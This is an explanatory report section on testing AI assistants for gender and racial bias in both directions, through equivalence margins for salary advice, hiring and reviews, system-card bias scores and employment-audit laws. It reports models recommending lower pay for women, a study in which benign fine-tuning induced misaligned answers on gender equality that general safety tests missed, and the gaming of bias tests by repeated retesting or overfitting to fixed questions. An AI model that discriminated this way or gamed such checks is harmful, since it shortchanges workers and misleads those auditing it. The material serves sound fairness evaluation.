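Read literally, the two principles favour neutrality. They don't tell developers to favour men or white people, and the order includes discrimination by race or sex among the faults it is meant to prevent. Vought's rules suggest that vendors test pairs of prompts on political topics, which can reveal bias in either direction. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the word "woke" appears in the rules only in the title of the order.

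However, the order names only one ideology, and enforcement could easily be just as one-sided. Axios reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. If agencies penalise models that seem to favour women and overlook those that favour men, the earlier calculation applies in reverse. If the standard error is 2 points and any advantage for women counts as a failure, a developer who wants a 95% chance of passing would have to aim for a gap of about 3.3 points in men's favour.

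The word "intentionally" creates another imbalance. A developer who leaves in place a stereotype the model learned from raw text has not intentionally encoded anything, but one who tries to remove it and slightly overcorrects might appear to have done so, even if the remaining bias is much smaller. Developers could then find it safest to correct less, even where a correction is justified, such as when a model advises women to ask for lower pay than men. A vendor could reduce this risk by explaining what it changed and showing that the model now treats both groups alike.

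No good evidence yet shows which effect is stronger. GPT-5.4-mini, released after the order, showed no clear racial or gender gap in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, which would fit a move towards neutrality. But it still recommended lower pay for women in the audit by Born and colleagues, and OpenAI could have changed its training for many reasons. To separate the order's effect from ordinary changes between models, researchers would need to run the same paired tests on several developers' models from before and after July 2025, and count bias in either direction as a failure.

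## Checking a correction in both directions

A developer that has narrowed a pay gap needs to know whether the remaining difference is small, whichever group it favors. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it is designed to detect a difference and, with too few answers, will often miss one that matters.

### Setting the margin before testing

Testers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference in either direction they will accept. For pay advice, it might be $1,000. They should write down the margin and their standard of fairness before they see any results. Otherwise, someone whose model shows a gap of $1,400 can decide afterwards that $1,500 was acceptable.

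The margin should depend on the harm a difference could do. With raises of 3% a year, $1,000 less in starting pay comes to about $11,500 over ten years. Testers who think that is too much can choose a smaller margin, but they will need more answers. Staying within the margin is not a legal defence, since Title VII does not allow an employer to pay someone even slightly less because of sex.

### How an equivalence test works

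An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester assumes that the model's gap is too large, and passes the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. This takes two tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap of $1,000 or more in men's favour and the other to rule out a gap that large in women's favour.

There is a simpler way to do the same calculation. The tester works out a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% at each end, and checks that all of it lies between −$1,000 and $1,000:

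interval = measured gap ± 1.645 × standard error

Suppose the model advises men to ask for $400 more than women, with a standard error of $300. The interval runs from about −$94 to $894, which is within $1,000 in both directions, so the model passes. The developer corrects it anyway, hoping to remove the remaining $400, and the next test shows a gap of $900 in women's favour. The interval is now about −$1,394 to −$407. The model fails because the interval includes gaps of more than $1,000 against men, although it would easily have passed a test that checked only for harm to women.

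These examples show how the result can differ from that of an ordinary significance test at the 5% level:

| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 for men | $300 | −$94 to $894 | No | Yes |
| $900 for women | $300 | −$1,394 to −$407 | Yes | No |
| $400 for men | $120 | $203 to $597 | Yes | Yes |
| $800 for men | $1,000 | −$845 to $2,445 | No | No |

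The last row is the dangerous one because a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the true gap might well be $2,000. In the row above it, the gap is almost certainly real but smaller than the testers had decided to worry about.

A two-sided margin also removes the incentive to overcorrect, because a developer has the best chance of passing by aiming for a gap of zero. With a standard error of $300, a model that treats men and women identically passes about 91% of the time. A true gap of $500 in either direction lowers the pass rate to about 51%, and a gap of $1,000 lowers it to 5%.

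If the suggested salaries have a standard deviation of $10,000, the tester needs about 2,200 answers for each gender to reach a standard error of $300 (√(2 × 10,000² ÷ 2,222) ≈ 300). Asking both versions of the same question can reduce this number, because part of the variation comes from differences between the questions.

### What to include in the test

Testers should judge advice and evaluations separately, because a model with opposite biases in the two, like Claude Sonnet 4.6, could look neutral in a combined score. Each task also needs its own measure and margin. The margins below are only illustrations:

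| Task | Cues to vary | Measure | Possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a salary | Name, stated gender, stored history | Average gap in dollars | $1,000 |
| Draft a letter | Phrasing, fluency, dialect, language | Quality score from raters who don't see the request | 0.1 points out of 5 |
| Recommend interviews | Name, graduation date, clubs and colleges | Gap in interview rates | 2 percentage points |
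| Write a review | Employee's name, manager's phrasing | Average rating | 0.1 points out of 5 |

A model that passes with one cue may fail with another, so each cue needs its own result. The questions should also be new to the model, because a model trained on a set of salary questions may have learned to answer only those questions evenly.

Averages can hide opposite gaps. If an assistant suggests $1,500 less to Black women than to Black men, and $1,500 more to white women than to white men, the average gender gap is zero. In the hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues, the share of candidates whom nearly all the post-trained models tended to reject ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. This range was wider than in the comparison by age alone.

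Requiring a pass for every combination makes it harder for a good model to get through, without making it easier for a bad one. If a neutral model has a 91% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it will pass all ten only about 38% of the time. Cutting the standard error from $300 to $200 raises the chance of passing all ten to about 99%, but requires 2.25 times as many answers per test.

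### Making sure that help has not got worse

A developer can close a gap by making the advice worse for everyone. Suppose an assistant told men to ask for $130,000 and women to ask for $126,000 before a correction, and tells both to ask for $120,000 afterwards. It would pass the equivalence test, but both men and women would be asking for less than before.

Testers should compare each group's results before and after the correction, and limit how far any group's results may fall. Asking for an unrealistically high salary could lose someone a job offer, so testers should also compare salary advice with real pay data. In hiring, they should check how many people the model accepts overall, as Karvonen and Marks did.

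The test should also include questions whose answers should change with the employee's circumstances, such as one from an employee who has already complained about her manager. An assistant that had learned from the correction to ignore everything personal would fail these questions.

### Why one test is not enough

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions and memory, and changing any of them can create a new gap in treatment. An employer should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or someone edits the standing instructions or what the assistant remembers. Stored history also grows without anyone editing it, so an assistant with memory needs checks at regular intervals too.

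Testers can use two sets of questions, a fixed set to compare results over time and a fresh set to check whether the model has merely adapted to the fixed one. They should also report every attempt. A model with a true gap of $1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing a single test, but if its developer keeps making trivial changes and retesting, the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is about 51%.

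Even training on an unrelated subject can change how a model treats people. In September 2026, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small open models on 1,000 questions and answers about subjects such as farming and breeding, where it is normal to select animals by sex. They had removed the few examples that another model judged to be unacceptable. They then asked the trained models 1,000 questions about equality between men and women, including fairness at work, and had GPT-5.6 Luna score how misaligned each answer was. The last two columns give the results of a general test of misalignment:

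| Model | Misaligned on gender equality, before | After | Misaligned on the general test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Scores on two other general safety tests also barely changed. A developer that relied on these three tests would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

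The questions about animals and those about people had a similar structure, and the models represented them similarly. Training therefore shifted the models' internal state in much the same direction for both. When Bakman and colleagues reduced this similarity during training, the number of misaligned answers fell substantially in most cases.

In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding up to 4,000 general safety training examples did not reliably help, but 50 good examples about the affected subject brought the models back to where they had started. To choose those examples, a developer must know which subject was affected, and it may not find out without testing that subject directly.

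The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for an ordinary employer. The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, and in the privacy experiment rewording them reduced the effect but did not remove it. All four models were small. The scores also don't show which sex the misaligned answers favoured.

But a more ordinary case supports the same conclusion. Bakman and colleagues took 391 questions that require a choice between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre, from Dolly, an existing public training set. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers than models trained on 391 random Dolly questions when asked, for example, which type of applicant to avoid, with disabled people and immigrants among the options. An employer that trains an assistant to compare suppliers should therefore check afterwards how it compares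 people.

### What developers publish

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, documents they release with new models. The 2026 cards describe some bias tests, but these are much narrower than the procedure above.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results on the multiple-choice benchmark BBQ. Its bias score can be positive or negative. A positive score means that the model's errors lean towards stereotypes, a negative score means that they lean away from them, and Anthropic treats zero as the best result. These are the scores for questions with enough information to answer:

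| Model | Correct answers | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | −0.91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | −1.84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | +1.77% |

The negative scores are a mild form of overcorrection. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet a book club, and the model must say who was forgetful. A model with a negative score is slightly more likely to reply that it can't tell when the text makes clear that it was the older person than when the text points to the younger one. The scores are small, and publishing the sign is good practice. However, each is an overall figure, so a lean towards stereotypes about gender could cancel out a lean away from stereotypes about age.

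Anthropic also compares responses to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness. The prompts in each pair differ in the political position of the request, not the identity of the user.

OpenAI's test is closer to career advice because it concerns the user. In the version described in OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6, the user gives a name more common among men or women, then makes a request. GPT-4o judges whether the answers differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. OpenAI chose the more than 600 requests because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, and it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. Its April card for GPT-5.5 included the same kind of test.

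Requests that exposed an old model's faults may miss new ones, including faults caused by a correction. The card's description also leaves the direction of the score unclear. In the 2024 study behind this test, OpenAI subtracted reversed stereotypes from harmful ones. If it still does so and treats the lowest number as the best, a model that had overcorrected could score better than a neutral one.

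The chapters on model safety and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cover topics such as harmful requests, deception and agents that ignore restrictions, but they do not include the comparison of names.

None of the bias tests described here varies the phrasing of a request while keeping the task the same, and none measures differences in salary advice, so an employer can't get this information from the cards. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that the companies that deploy a model test it for fairness and disclose how they personalise it, because they are closer to its users. It also recommends that the model's developer fund research into how decisions during development affect fairness.

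### What the law requires employers to check

The best-known audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

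The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. As in the four-fifths rule, this is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects women at a higher rate than men, men have the lower ratio, so the audit works in both directions. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not set a minimum ratio or require comparisons by age or disability.

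Enforcement has been weak. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. The city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to a December 2025 report.

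The EU's AI Act covers more uses. It classes AI systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and some allocation of work as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document their tests and reassess the system after a substantial modification. Employers must monitor the system, assign people to oversee it and tell affected workers about it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For employment systems, the provider normally does the assessment itself, so employers don't get an independent audit like New York's under the Act.

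US state laws mostly forbid discriminatory results without prescribing a test. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline, and has required them to tell people when they use it. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make testing relevant to a discrimination claim, including how recent it was, what it covered and how the employer responded. They don't require an audit, but they give employers a good reason to repeat their tests. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required regular impact assessments, but legislators postponed it before it took effect and have repeatedly tried to narrow it.

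An audit of selection rates could pick up a difference caused by phrasing, but only indirectly. If a screening tool marks down tentative cover letters and more women write them, the ratio for women will fall, though the auditor won't know why. If an employee asks an assistant for a letter and receives a plainer one because of how she asked, there is no selection rate to audit. To find that difference reliably, someone has to send the same request in both styles:

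| Check | What it compares | Can it show bias in either direction? | Would it catch a difference caused by phrasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's BBQ score | Answers about people with stated traits | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's name test | Answers to users with men's and women's names | Unclear | No |
| New York City's audit | Selection rates by sex and race | Yes | Only if it changes who is selected, and without identifying the cause |
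| EU AI Act | Whatever the provider decides to test | Yes, if the provider tests for it | Only if the provider varies phrasing |
| Illinois and California rules | No required comparison | Yes, if the employer tests for it | Only if the employer varies phrasing |
| Paired test with rewritten requests | Answers to softened and direct versions of one request | Yes, with a two-sided margin | Yes |
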